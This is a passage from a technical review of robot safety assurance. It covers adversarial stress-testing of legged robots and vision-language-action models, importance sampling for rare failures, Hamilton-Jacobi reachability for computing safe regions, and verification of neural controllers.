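The same method also toppled a simulated Unitree A1 robot under a conventional model-based controller, so the weakness is not limited to neural networks. A policy trained with random pushes of up to 100 newtons, changing five times a second, withstood larger forces than one trained without them, but an adversary with the same 100-newton limit still knocked it over.

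### Repair and repeat attack

Shi and colleagues then trained the competition controller further, replacing the random disturbances with the adversary's in 5% of cases. They kept the share low because a robot that falls constantly in training becomes overcautious. Speed tracking hardly changed, with the average error rising by at most 0.008 m/s on any terrain.

New adversaries trained against the repaired controller could not make the robot fall with orientation errors of up to 5 degrees, although 3 degrees had been enough before the repair. The physical robot also stayed upright under attack while the operator disturbed it. The repair's drawbacks were negligible.

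In an experiment on the simple policy, the researchers let the first adversary push the robot to one side only, then trained the policy on those pushes. A second adversary, free to push either way, made the robot fall again, mostly by pushing it towards the other side. Training on a failure repairs that failure and perhaps similar ones, so researchers need to search again after each repair.

### Humanoids

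The Unitree G1 humanoid gave a similar result. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots*, trained an adversary that alters the readings, the commands to the joints, the joint gains and the torques. It also decides when to act, and pays a fixed penalty $\lambda$ for each step on which it does:

$$\max \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \hat R(s_t, a_t)\Big] - \lambda \sum_t b_t, \qquad b_t \in \{0, 1\}.$$

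The adversary receives the reward $\hat R$ for causing falls and instability, and $b_t$ is 1 when it acts. With this penalty, the adversary did not disturb the robot on flat ground but attacked when the robot was about to climb stairs. An engineer can use the attack times to identify when the gait is fragile.

A policy trained with random perturbations succeeded in 94.4% of simulated runs under random perturbations and in none under the adversary's, although both kinds of perturbation had the same limits. After training against the adversary, the success rate was 97.4% under random perturbations and 95.7% under the adversary's. On the real robot, Zhang and colleagues made 20 attempts with each policy on each of five terrains. The policy trained with random perturbations completed 64 of its 100 attempts and the adversarially trained one completed 90, with the largest gain on stairs, from 9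 to 17 out of 20. Some of the gain may come from longer training, because the adversarial stage starts from a policy that can already walk.

### Vision-language-action models

For robot-arm models, searches have mostly varied the scene. In *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) adjusted 25 numbers that set the positions of objects, the camera, the lighting and the colours in ten LIBERO tasks. They compared three ways of choosing these numbers, with 3,200 runs for each.

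Random sampling makes small random changes to the standard scene. CMA-ES, a standard black-box optimiser, draws eight scenes at a time from a bell-shaped distribution and shifts the distribution towards those that caused the most failures. Quality-diversity search, the third method, divides scenes into 10,000 cells according to the activity they produce inside the model. A scene scores well if it causes more failures than earlier scenes in its cell, so a new kind of failure scores higher than a repeated one. Unlike the other two, this method needs access to the model's internals.

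CMA-ES tended to return many versions of a few failures, while the quality-diversity search found more varied scenes for all three models. The table gives the unmodified models' success rates (%) on standard scenes and on scenes from each search.

| Scenes | π0-FAST | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 96.8 | 96.2 | 98.4 |
| Random sampling | 29.2 | 56.3 | 77.4 |
| CMA-ES | 27.9 | 45.8 | 55.0 |
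| Quality-diversity search | 54.8 | 47.2 | 38.0 |

Zhao and colleagues ran each scene four times and kept only those where the model both failed and succeeded at least once, so even the rates in the random row are not failure rates for typical scenes. No method was best at finding hard scenes for every model. The diverse search found the hardest scenes for π0.5, the strongest model, but the easiest for π0-FAST.

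It is reasonable to exclude scenes that always cause failure, because the task may have become impossible. When the researchers instead sampled uniformly over the whole permitted range, π0-FAST failed every run in every scene. But the exclusion can also hide possible tasks at which the model always fails, which are the most serious findings for a safety assessor.

Here too, the repair helped mainly on scenes from the search that supplied its training data. Zhao and colleagues trained π0.5 on its own successful runs from the diverse search. Its success rate rose from 38.0 to 81.8% on unseen scenes from that search, but only from 55.0 to 58.0% on the CMA-ES scenes. None of the three searches injected sensor or actuator faults, so they don't show which faults would make these models fail.

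### Importance sampling: how likely is a rare failure?

A search concentrates on bad conditions, so the share of its runs that fail says nothing about service. Importance sampling corrects for this. The tester draws disturbances from a distribution $q$ that favours dangerous ones, and weights each failure by how probable its disturbance is under the service distribution $p$:

$$\hat P_{\text{fail}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\, \mathbb{1}[\text{run } i \text{ fails}], \qquad w_i = \frac{p(d_i)}{q(d_i)}.$$

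If $q$ produces a particular bump in the floor 50 times as often as $p$ does, a fall over that bump counts as a fiftieth of a failure. The estimate is correct on average because the $q$ in the weight cancels the $q$ in the sampling. *Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling* (Lipkis and Agogino, 2023) combines the two approaches by using a learned adversary to guide the sampling.

In *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, He, Tian and colleagues (2026) estimated how often a simulated Go2 quadruped fails on bumpy ground. They trained a small network to predict failure from the robot's state and the terrain, then used its scores to choose bumps and hollows from 10,000 candidates. The estimated failure rate was 3.6 in 10,000 runs, counting both falls and runs in which the robot got stuck. At that rate, 120,000 random runs would produce about 43 failures,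 while the same number of runs on terrain chosen using the scores produced at least 681.

The method becomes unreliable when $q$ rarely samples a disturbance that $p$ makes fairly likely. If that disturbance causes a failure, the failure gets a very large weight when it is sampled, and the estimate is too low when it isn't. *Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (2025) warns that this happens when there are several distinct kinds of failure and the sampling finds only some of them.

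Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, limit the damage by drawing a share $\alpha$ of runs from the suspected failure region and the rest from $p$ itself. Then $q$ is never less than $(1-\alpha)p$, so no weight can exceed $W = 1/(1-\alpha)$. Because weighted results are no longer zeros and ones, the Clopper–Pearson bound does not apply. With confidence $1-\delta$, they use

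$$P_{\text{fail}} \le \hat P_{\text{fail}} + \sqrt{\frac{2\hat V \ln(2/\delta)}{N}} + \frac{7\,W \ln(2/\delta)}{3(N-1)},$$

where $\hat V$ is the variance of the weighted results. If the suspected region is accurate, $\hat V$ is small and the bound tightens quickly.

On a simulated drone with a true failure rate of about 1.37%, a million runs gave a bound of 1.38%, compared with 1.43% from random trials. The gain matters little in practice, because a failure that common is easy to measure. The learned failure region also missed some failures, so Dietrich and colleagues drew only 15% of the runs from it.

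Weighting can also make a hardware test less informative than it looks. He and colleagues ran 50 weighted trials of a real arm placing a banana on a plate. A standard measure of how many equally weighted trials would be worth as much is

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

and here it came to 12.4. The estimated failure rate of the original policy was 11.2%, with a 95% interval from 6.2 to 16.7%.

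Their quadruped gives another reason to measure again after a repair. Training on the dangerous terrain and adding a switch that chooses between the old and new policies lowered the estimated failure rate to 1.5 in 10,000. In the paired runs, the new system avoided 681 of the old one's failures but failed in 335 runs where the old one had succeeded.

### Mining the failures of camera-based controllers

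Searching for images that make a camera-based controller fail is hard because an image contains so many numbers, and most combinations of them aren't pictures of anything. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal, 2024) instead searches over the positions from which the robot's camera takes the images. Its example is a simulated Cessna taxiing along a runway. A neural network estimates the aircraft's sideways offset and heading error from a wing camera, and a simple rule turns those estimates into steering.

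The procedure has three steps:

1. Sample about a million combinations of position, heading, time of day and cloud cover, render the image for each in a flight simulator, and record the steering that the controller chooses.
2. Compute the reachable tube, meaning the starting states from which that steering takes the aircraft off the runway within ten seconds.
3. Inspect the images that the aircraft sees on its way from those states.

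For the second step they compute

$$V(x) = \min_{0 \le \tau \le T} \ell\big(x(\tau)\big),$$

where $\ell$ is the signed distance to the edge of the runway. If $V(x)$ is zero or less, the aircraft leaves the runway. The value at one state follows from the values at the states just after it, so the computation needs one image per sampled state, whereas a simulated run needs a new image at every step. It took about 15 hours. Chakraborty and colleagues estimate that simulating a million runs of six seconds each would have taken 70 days. An older method that computes $V$ on a grid took about 19 hours, so most of the saving comes from the reachability calculation and little from the neural network that they use to represent $V$.

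From some positions the aircraft left the runway in the morning but not at night. The images showed that in daylight the network mistook a marking at the side of the runway for the centreline and steered towards it, whereas in the dark it could not detect the marking. Few testers would have thought to check whether good light makes the controller worse. From other positions the aircraft failed only at night, when the real centreline was too dim.

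This method flags only the image errors that lead off the runway, including small ones. Its results depend on how realistic the rendered images are and how accurate the network that approximates $V$ is. The network can mislabel a state, so testers should confirm each failure by simulating it, as Chakraborty and colleagues did for their examples.

### Are worst cases too unlikely to matter?

Real disturbances aren't chosen to make a robot fail, which somewhat limits what the ETH Zurich result shows about ordinary operation. Its adversary observed the robot and coordinated false readings with badly timed commands, whereas ordinary estimation errors aren't timed this way. Shi and colleagues call the risk of meeting such a failure in operation "non-negligible", but their measurements show only that errors get large enough to cause one, not how often they follow the necessary pattern.

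But small probabilities add up over a fleet. Suppose a sequence that makes a robot fall begins once in a billion seconds of walking. A thousand robots that each walk eight hours a day, 250 days a year, would together fall about seven times a year.

The estimate of a disturbance's probability may also be wrong. A model that treats each reading's error as independent, and equally likely to be positive or negative, gives 50 positive errors in a row a probability of about one in $10^{15}$, but a sensor with a constant positive bias produces such a run every second. Two rare events may also share a cause. For example, slipping on wet ground can disturb the orientation estimate just as the operator corrects the robot's course.

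Some evidence suggests that adversaries also expose weaknesses that matter in ordinary use. The G1 humanoid's gains on real stairs, gravel and grass were measured with no adversary present.

### Does a failed search show that the controller is safe?

When a search finds no failures, the search method may be poor. The trained adversary made the simple walking policy fail, which 97 of 100 people could not do. Three single-channel adversaries could not make the competition controller fail, but every adversary that combined channels did. *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore* (Koren and Kochenderfer, 2020) describes how an adversary rewarded for likely disturbances may learn to choose only those and never cause a failure. In the paper's simulated street crossing, a search algorithm designed for better exploration found collisions in scenarios where other reinforcement-learning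 methods could not.

The failed attack at 5 degrees is therefore some evidence, but not proof, that the repaired ANYmal controller is robust, since the same method had toppled the original at 3 degrees. The evidence would be stronger if several searches with different rewards, starting points and algorithms had failed, because Shi and colleagues found that each training run tends to settle on a single attack.

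Testers can also check the search itself by planting a weakness and seeing whether the search finds it. In another experiment, Shi and colleagues deliberately left sideways pushes out of a policy's training, and their adversary found that gap. A search that misses a planted weakness can't be trusted when it finds nothing, and even one that finds every planted weakness can still miss a real one.

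## Computing the region in which a robot can stay safe

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability uses a model of the robot's motion and a bound on the disturbance to calculate the safe region, where some controller can avoid the failure set for ever. The calculation covers every disturbance in the test envelope, including sequences that a search for bad disturbances might miss. Such a search starts from one controller and can only find failures, so it cannot show that a robot can stay safe. A similar reachability calculation shows how much of the safe region a particular learned controller fails to use.

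### A game between controller and disturbance

The method treats the disturbance as an opponent. At each step the controller chooses a command, the opponent sees it and chooses a disturbance within the bound, and the robot moves. The controller tries to keep the margin $g(x)$ high, and the opponent tries to push it below zero, which means into the failure set. The value $V(x)$ is the lowest margin that ever occurs from state $x$ onwards if both sides play perfectly. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions*, use the discrete Isaacs equation for it:

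$$V(x) = \min\Big\{\, g(x),\; \max_{u \in \mathcal{U}} \min_{d \in \mathcal{D}} V\big(f(x,u,d)\big) \Big\}.$$

Here $\mathcal{U}$ contains the commands the motors can carry out, $\mathcal{D}$ contains the disturbances the envelope allows, and $f(x,u,d)$ is the state one step later. The minimum over $d$ selects the most harmful disturbance for a given command, and the maximum over $u$ selects the command that best limits the harm. The outer minimum takes the smaller of the present margin and the resulting future margin, so a crash still counts even if later states are safe.

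The safe region consists of the states where $V(x) \ge 0$. In such a state both terms in the braces are at least zero, so the robot is outside the failure set and some command takes it to another state with $V \ge 0$ whatever the disturbance does. The same argument applies in each new state, so the robot can stay outside the failure set indefinitely. If $V(x)$ is negative, the opponent can respond to any command in a way that keeps the value negative, and with perfect play it eventually brings the margin below zero.

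The equation also has incorrect solutions. For example, a constant $V$ lower than every margin satisfies the equation but makes every state count as unsafe. The correct solution is the largest one.

A negative value means some allowed disturbance can force a failure, even if that disturbance is very unlikely. The equation also assumes the controller knows the state $x$ exactly, so it does not cover sensor faults as it stands.

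For the safe region of one particular controller $\pi$, the engineer replaces the best command with the one that $\pi$ gives:

$$V^{\pi}(x) = \min\Big\{\, g(x),\; \min_{d \in \mathcal{D}} V^{\pi}\big(f(x,\pi(x),d)\big) \Big\}.$$

No controller can do better than the best command, so $V^\pi$ is never higher than $V$, and the controller's own safe region lies inside the safe region.

### A robot braking in front of a wall

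Suppose a robot drives towards a wall at 2 m/s and can brake at 4 m/s². Its stopping distance is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration, or $2^2/(2 \times 4) = 0.5$ metres. If a disturbance such as a tailwind or a downhill slope can push it forward at up to 1 m/s², its net deceleration in the worst case is 3 m/s², and it needs 0.67 metres to stop.

With the distance to the wall as the margin, the value has a simple formula. For a robot at distance $p$ that approaches at speed $v$,

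$$V(p, v) = p - \frac{v^2}{2(a - b)},$$

where $a$ is the braking limit and $b$ is the bound on the push. This is the distance that remains when the robot has stopped. (A negative result is how far beyond the wall's surface it would have needed to go.)

A learned controller that never brakes harder than 3 m/s² slows at only 2 m/s² against the same push, so it needs 1.0 metre to stop from 2 m/s. If the robot starts 0.8 metres away at that speed, the best controller stops it with 13 centimetres to spare, while the learned one needs another 20 centimetres. Better training could prevent a crash from there, but from 0.6 metres no controller can guarantee a stop. A fault that weakens the brakes shrinks the safe region of both controllers.

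Ordinary testing could easily miss this, because without a push the learned controller needs 0.67 metres to stop, so it stops safely from 0.8 metres every time.

### Filling in a grid

Most robots have no such formula, and engineers compute $V$ numerically:

1. Divide each quantity in the state, such as distance and speed, into a range of values. Their combinations form a grid.
2. Set $V_0(x) = g(x)$ at every grid point.
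3. Update every point from the previous round's values, trying the available commands and disturbances:

$$V_{k+1}(x) = \min\Big\{ g(x),\; \max_{u} \min_{d} V_k\big(f(x,u,d)\big) \Big\}.$$

4. Repeat until the values stop changing.

The next state usually falls between grid points, so the software interpolates. After $k$ rounds, $V_k(x)$ is the margin that the controller can guarantee throughout the next $k$ steps. The computed safe region never grows between rounds. Because the iteration starts from $g$, it approaches the correct solution from above and avoids the false ones.

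For the robot at 0.6 metres and 2 m/s, with steps of a tenth of a second, the value starts at 60 centimetres and falls to 41.5, 26, 13.5 and 4 over the first four rounds. It turns negative in the fifth round and settles at −6.7 centimetres. A calculation that stopped at 0.4 seconds would have classified this state as safe. The number of rounds matters as much as the fineness of the grid. A region computed for a fixed horizon guarantees safety only up to that horizon.

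The finished grid also stores the best command at each point. A safety filter can look these commands up while the robot runs.

### Why grids stop at a few dimensions

With $M$ values for each of $n$ quantities, the grid has $M^n$ points. The braking robot has two quantities, so 50 values of each make 2,500 points. *Scalable Learning of Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Herbert, Choi and colleagues, 2021) considers a drone whose state has ten quantities, which makes about $10^{17}$ points. At the paper's estimate of a millisecond per point, the calculation would take about three million years. *Refining Almost-Safe Value Functions on the Fly* (Tonkens, Kojima and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual limit as fewer than six dimensions. A walking humanoid has twelve leg joints, each with an angle and a speed, so even ten values of each quantity would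 need $10^{24}$ points, without counting the motion of the body.

Some systems can be split into smaller ones. The drone's forward, sideways and vertical motions hardly affect one another as long as it stays nearly level, so Herbert and colleagues replaced the ten-dimensional grid with two four-dimensional grids and one two-dimensional grid. This reduced the calculation to about three hours. The result is exact only if each part's motion can be calculated without reference to the others, which is seldom true of a walking robot because all its legs push on the same body.

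### Neural approximations of the value function

A neural network can represent $V$ without a grid. To train it, the software samples random states, measures how far the network is from satisfying the equation at each one, and adjusts the network to reduce the error. *DeepReach*, an early method of this kind, made it practical to solve problems with more dimensions. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) reports accurate value functions on benchmark problems with up to 80 dimensions.

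Reinforcement learning can also estimate this region, without equations for $f$. Oh and colleagues train one network to choose commands, another to choose disturbances and a third to estimate the resulting value, using only a simulator that returns the next state. On an inverted pendulum, where the true region can be computed on a grid, the learned region nearly matched it. They also trained a value function for a simulated quadruped with 36 dimensions, too many to compute a reference on a grid.

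These methods no longer guarantee that every state in the computed region is safe. A small error in $V$ near zero moves the boundary of the region, and some unsafe states then count as safe. If the learned opponent is weak, the region comes out too large because the opponent misses disturbances that would cause failures, just as a weak search does.

Givens, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *ConDR*, trace part of the problem to how training penalises errors. They work in continuous time, where $V$ also depends on the time remaining, $\tau$. The network's error is the residual

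$$r = \frac{\partial V}{\partial \tau} - \max_u \min_d \nabla V \cdot f(x,u,d).$$

$V$ should fall as the time remaining, $\tau$, grows, because the opponent has more chances to cause a failure. A positive residual means $V$ falls too slowly, which can leave the learned value above the true one and make unsafe states look safe. A negative residual makes the learned safe region too small. *DeepReach* penalises both equally, although only positive residuals lead to crashes.

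ConDR instead trains the network towards a residual of $-\epsilon$, a small distance on the safe side, and penalises deviations above and below that target separately. Another term in the training objective prevents the network from settling on the useless answer that every state is unsafe. Givens and colleagues prove that the exact solution of this shifted problem, $V_\epsilon$, satisfies

$$V - \epsilon\tau \;\le\; V_\epsilon \;\le\; V.$$

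It therefore never marks an unsafe state as safe, and how conservative it can be is bounded. For the braking robot, with $\epsilon$ at 0.1 metres per second and a horizon of one second, the boundary would move by at most 10 centimetres.

The proof applies to the exact solution, which a trained network only approximates. If the residual were known to stay below some number $\delta$ at every state, the engineer could restore the guarantee by requiring a value above $\delta T$ instead of above zero, where $T$ is the horizon. But training and testing check only finitely many states, so this bound holds only with some probability. On four simulated systems with three to 13 dimensions, ConDR marked fewer unsafe states as safe than two earlier methods did and led to fewer collisions. All four tests used a horizon of one second.

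### Checking a learned region one neighbourhood at a time

An engineer can also treat the learned value as unreliable and prove safety separately for the states that matter. *Certifiable Reachability Learning Using a New Lipschitz Continuous Value Function* (Li, Lee and colleagues, 2024) does this for a race between two small drones. The rear drone has to overtake the other and fly through a gate with a radius of 30 centimetres, without entering the disturbed air around its rival. The drones' positions and velocities give the problem twelve dimensions. The rear drone can accelerate at up to 1 m/s² along each axis, and the disturbance is an unpredictable part of the other drone's acceleration, up to 0.1 m/s².

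Li and colleagues first learn a value function and a controller by reinforcement learning. The drone must reach a target as well as avoid failure, and the usual equation for such tasks can have several solutions. They multiply margins at later steps by a discount factor below one, which gives the equation a single solution. The discount doesn't change any margin's sign, so the exact region stays the same.

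The proof then works on a small ball of starting states:

1. Simulate the learned controller from the centre of the ball with no disturbance, and record the states and commands.
2. Bound how far any other run with the same commands could stray from the recorded one.
3. Subtract the effect of that distance from the recorded margins at every step.

If the reduced margins stay positive until the drone is certain to have reached its target, every state in the ball is safe. The bound in the second step is

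$$\Delta_t = L_x^{\,t}\,\varepsilon_x + \sum_{k=0}^{t-1} L_x^{\,k}\, L_d\, \varepsilon_d.$$

Here $\varepsilon_x$ is the radius of the ball and $\varepsilon_d$ is the largest disturbance. $L_x$ is the largest factor by which one step can magnify a difference between two states, and $L_d$ is the corresponding factor for a difference in disturbance. The ball also allows for error in the drone's estimate of its own state, as long as that error is smaller than the radius.

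Such checks are local and short because the bound includes powers of $L_x$. If each step can magnify a difference by 10%, one centimetre can grow to about four in 15 steps, the length of the drone check, and to about 17 in 30 steps. *Disturbance-Robust Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes the same difficulty with a similar bound, where looking too far ahead eventually shrinks the region that the method can prove safe. Li and colleagues also give a slower check that uses optimisation to find a tighter bound, and both of their checks can run ten times a second.

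Simulations show why the extra step is worthwhile. When Li and colleagues started the drone from states that the network marked as safe, it failed in 11% of runs, even though the disturbances were random rather than the worst possible. It never failed from states that the tighter check had certified. In a simulated highway overtaking task, the failure rate was 0.8% in the learned region and zero in the certified one.

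The check rejects some states from which the drone would succeed, because the proof replays fixed commands, whereas a real controller would correct its course.

On real drones, overtaking succeeded from all 50 certified starting states. That count excludes a few crashes that the researchers attribute to low batteries and to sunlight interfering with the motion-capture cameras. Excluding them is fair in a test of the theorem, which assumes full thrust and accurate positions. But a low battery weakens the motors and camera interference is a sensor fault, and the certificate does not protect an operator against either.

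### Learning where safety is possible

Reinforcement learning maximises an average over starting conditions, so it can produce a controller that is unsafe from rare starts where safety is difficult but possible. Training on the worst start does not fix this if no controller can stay safe from there. For example, the braking robot hits the wall whatever it does if it starts 0.3 metres away at 2 m/s. If an adversary always picked this start, the controller would learn nothing, because every controller would get the same score.

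The engineer therefore needs to know before training which conditions are feasible, which is what reachability analysis is meant to determine. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (Yu et al., 2026) presents Feasibility-Guided Exploration, a method that finds the feasible conditions and trains the controller at the same time. A condition $\theta$ can include the starting state, the robot's physics and the failure set. In one example, it combines a car's speed relative to the car in front with the strongest acceleration that the weather allows.

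The method relies on an asymmetry. If the physics has no randomness, one safe run proves that a condition is feasible. A crash proves nothing, because a better controller might have avoided it. So and colleagues store every condition that any version of the controller has survived, and train a classifier on a mixture of these stored successes and the current controller's results. For a feasible condition, the ideal classifier's output is

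$$q(\theta) = \frac{\alpha\, p_D(\theta) + (1-\alpha)\, s(\theta)\, \rho(\theta)}{\alpha\, p_D(\theta) + (1-\alpha)\, \rho(\theta)},$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of examples from the store, $p_D$ and $\rho$ are how densely the store and the current runs cover $\theta$, and $s$ is the current controller's success rate there. Suppose that $\alpha$ is 0.9 and the two densities are equal. A condition that an earlier controller survived but the current one always fails still scores 0.9. An impossible condition is never in the store and never produces a success, so it scores zero.

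The method then uses the classifier to allocate training runs. Some runs come from the original distribution of conditions, some explore conditions not yet classified as feasible, and the rest rehearse conditions that the method has solved before but the current controller handles badly. In a task with a simulated one-legged hopper, the hard part was a small gap between two platforms. By the middle of training, about a third of the samples were at the gap, and the hopper eventually learned to stay safe there. Without the exploration runs, the method solved far fewer hard conditions, and without rehearsal, training became unstable.

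Across the benchmarks, So and colleagues report over 50% more coverage of challenging conditions than the best existing method. They counted a condition as feasible if any of the compared methods kept the system safe under it, since nobody knows the true feasible region for these tasks.

This method estimates the safe region from stored conditions in which a controller has kept the robot safe, at least for the length of the run. A condition that isn't stored may be unsafe, or it may be one that no controller has solved yet. A converged grid calculation also identifies the states where safety is impossible. The classifier's guarantee assumes ideal training, and So and colleagues cannot prove that the training converges. With random pushes, one successful run would no longer show that a condition is safe, because the robot might have survived by luck.

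### A quadruped on slippery ground, kicked and dragged

Legged robots complicate grid methods because their physics changes abruptly when they switch gait or land after a jump. Borquez, Peng and Bansal (2026), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Hybrid Systems*, extend the grid method to such hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with switches between modes. They keep one value function per mode. In each round, the software compares staying in the current mode with every permitted switch and keeps the best result. If the physics forces a switch, it compares only the permitted switches. The computation grows with the square of the number of modes, which is slow compared with its exponential growth in the number of dimensions.

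They tested the method on a Unitree Go1, a quadruped with twelve motors, on a course with poles, a slope, a low overhang and slippery ground. To keep the grid small, they described the robot by four numbers: its two coordinates on the floor, its heading and its forward speed. The planner chose speed, turning and one of four gaits, and a separate walking controller moved the legs. For the planner, they computed the states from which the robot could reach the goal without hitting an obstacle. The grid had 980,000 points per mode and took about seven hours to compute. Adding one more quantity with 50 values would have increased that to about two weeks.

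The disturbance has to cover everything that the four numbers omit, including slipping and the walking controller's errors. Borquez and colleagues bounded it at 0.5 m/s of unwanted body velocity, based on empirical estimates. They then simulated 100 runs per planner at each of three disturbance levels. The table shows what percentage of the runs that reached the goal had no collision. The two comparison planners plan 2.5 seconds ahead, and one has an added safety constraint.

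| Disturbance | Reachability planner | Short-horizon planner | Short-horizon planner with safety constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 99 | 100 |
| 0.2 m/s | 99 | 84 | 90 |
| 0.4 m/s | 81 | 48 | 44 |

The reachability planner performed best, but it collided in almost a fifth of runs at a disturbance level below its assumed bound of 0.5 m/s. Borquez and colleagues explain that the added disturbance and the model's own errors can together exceed this bound. They also write the level as $\sigma$, which usually means a standard deviation. If it does here, and the disturbance follows a bell curve, then at a level of 0.4 the disturbance exceeds 0.5 m/s along a given axis about a fifth of the time. The collisions were shallow, averaging about 5 centimetres deep on a grid with points 10 centimetres apart. A grid calculation is approximate, so obstacles need a safety margin at least as large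 as its error.

In tests on the real Go1, people kicked and dragged the robot and put slippery plastic film on the floor. The robot reached the goal without a collision in all ten trials, with both a model-based and a learned walking controller. In one run someone pulled it back towards the overhang, and the planner switched it to crawling again. Ten trials are too few to rule out a fairly high failure rate, and the guarantee applies to the kicks only if their effect stayed below 0.5 m/s.

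The failure set here contains only the obstacles. The four numbers do not include the robot's balance, so the calculation cannot show whether a kick will knock it over. That depends on the walking controller, the part that failed to keep the robot upright against an adversary in the ANYmal experiments.

### Updating the region when the wind changes

A region computed for calm air is too large in a storm, so a robot that measures a stronger disturbance should recompute it. Starting again from $g$ is slow, so Herbert and colleagues start from the previous region, assuming that a modest change in wind moves the boundary only a little. They also run the calculation on a coarse grid before refining it. With the calculation for their drone split into three parts, an update from scratch took 3.1 hours. Starting from the previous region reduced this to 22 minutes, and adding the coarse grid reduced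 it to two minutes.

Two minutes is still a long time for a drone in a gust. Tonkens and colleagues work with smaller models, of up to four dimensions. In their tests on real robots, a desktop computer with a powerful graphics card ran two to five rounds of the calculation per second. They flew a drone through a narrow passage with a fan blowing into it. The drone got through in nine of ten trials when the safe region was updated, but the wind pushed it into the wall every time when the region had been computed for still air.

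In the experiment, the researchers measured the disturbance bounds for different fan speeds beforehand, simulated the airflow sensor and tracked the drone's position with motion capture. The results show that the recalculation can be fast enough, but leave open whether a drone could estimate the wind well enough without this help.

A robot can also avoid recalculating the region in flight by using regions computed in advance. *From Space to Time* (2025) describes a drone with five such regions, for wind bounds evenly spaced from zero to the maximum. The drone measures the wind and uses the region for the smallest bound above the measurement. It is somewhat too cautious when the wind falls between two bounds, but it switches regions immediately.

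Updating the region quickly does not always keep the robot safe. Suppose that the braking robot is 0.8 metres from the wall at 2 m/s when the bound on the push rises from 1 to 2 m/s². It now needs 1.0 metre to stop, so it is outside the new region, and recalculating cannot put it back inside. The region in use may also be wrong while an update is running, since the methods guarantee safety only once the values have settled. In simulated tests by Tonkens and colleagues, a ground robot discovered an obstacle, recomputed its region from scratch, and collided because the result came too late.

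### Choosing the disturbance bound

The size of the safe region depends heavily on a number that the engineer has to supply. For the braking robot at 2 m/s:

| Bound on the push (m/s²) | Distance needed (m) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 2.00 |
| 3.9 | 20 |
| 4 or more | No distance is enough |

If the bound is too small, the result no longer guarantees safety. An engineer who assumes a push of at most 1 m/s² will let the robot come within 0.67 metres of the wall before it brakes. If the real push is 2 m/s², the robot hits the wall at about 1.2 m/s, even though the calculation was correct for the assumed push.

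If the bound on the disturbance is too large, the safe region is empty. A push stronger than the brakes can drive the robot into the wall from any distance, even if the robot starts at rest. *On the Limits of Robust Control Under Adversarial Disturbances* (Trodden, Maestre and Ishii, 2025) derives conditions under which no controller can keep a linear system within its limits. For unstable systems, the disturbance size at which this happens depends largely on how fast small deviations grow.

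A simplified balancing robot shows how suddenly this can happen. Suppose that its lean grows by 20% between corrections, that one correction can remove at most 1 degree, and that a push can add up to $w$ degrees. From a lean of $r$ degrees, the next lean can be as large as $1.2r - 1 + w$, and it must not exceed $r$. This gives

$$r \le \frac{1 - w}{0.2}.$$

Without pushes, the robot can recover from leans of up to 5 degrees. This limit, $r$, falls to 2.5 degrees with pushes of up to 0.5 degrees, and to 1 degree with pushes of up to 0.8. The safe region must also be wide enough to contain the largest push, $w$, so $w \le r$, which holds only for pushes of up to about 0.83 degrees. At 0.84 degrees there is no safe region, so an engineer who rounds the bound on pushes up for caution can lose a usable result.

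An empty region means that disturbances that always push the robot in the worst way would eventually make it fall, although it may not fall soon in practice. The useful response is usually to measure the disturbance more accurately, fit stronger motors or restrict where the robot may work.

Engineers can estimate the disturbance bound from data, but the actual disturbance may still exceed it. Herbert and colleagues fit a statistical model to measured wind and use a 99.7% bound. If the wind were drawn independently at each of 50 steps per second, it would exceed that bound about every seven seconds. A single excess seldom causes a crash, because the calculation assumes the worst disturbance at every step, but safety is then guaranteed only with some probability. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) also calibrates the disturbance set from data, for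 a network that has learned to predict the robot's future.

A claim of safety should therefore state the bound, the data used to estimate it and the size of the safe region at several larger bounds. If a slightly larger bound would make the region much smaller or empty, the claim depends on the accuracy of one estimate.

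## Proving that a particular neural controller is safe

The safe region assumes the best possible commands, but the network on the robot may output others. To prove that this network is safe, engineers bound everything the robot can do under the network's commands. Forward verification does this for a set of starting states at once.

### Following a set of states

The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a set of starting states, usually a box, which gives a range for each quantity in the state.
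2. Bound the commands that the network can output for states in that set.
3. Combine those commands with the model of the robot and the allowed disturbances to bound the next states.
4. Check whether the new set overlaps the failure set. If it does not, return to step 2 with the new set.

Exact sets are usually too hard to compute, so the software computes larger sets that are certain to contain them. If none of these overlaps the failure set, the robot is safe for as many steps as the calculation covers. If one does, either the robot can fail or the overlap is a false alarm caused by the extra states in the computed set.

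A simple example is a system with one variable, $x$, which starts between 0.9 and 1.1. Its controller is a tiny network, $u = -2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, where ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The disturbance $d$ stays within ±0.5, and the next value of $x$ is $x + 0.1(u + d)$.

Plain interval arithmetic bounds each quantity separately. The command lies between −2.2 and −1.8, so the next state lies between

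$$0.9 + 0.1(-2.2 - 0.5) = 0.63 \quad\text{and}\quad 1.1 + 0.1(-1.8 + 0.5) = 0.97.$$

These bounds are correct but loose. The upper bound combines $x = 1.1$ with $u = -1.8$, a command the controller gives only at $x = 0.9$. Tracking how $u$ depends on $x$ avoids this mismatch. Since $x$ is positive, $u$ equals $-2x$ and the next state is $0.8x + 0.1d$, which lies between 0.67 and 0.93.

The difference is small after one step but grows quickly:

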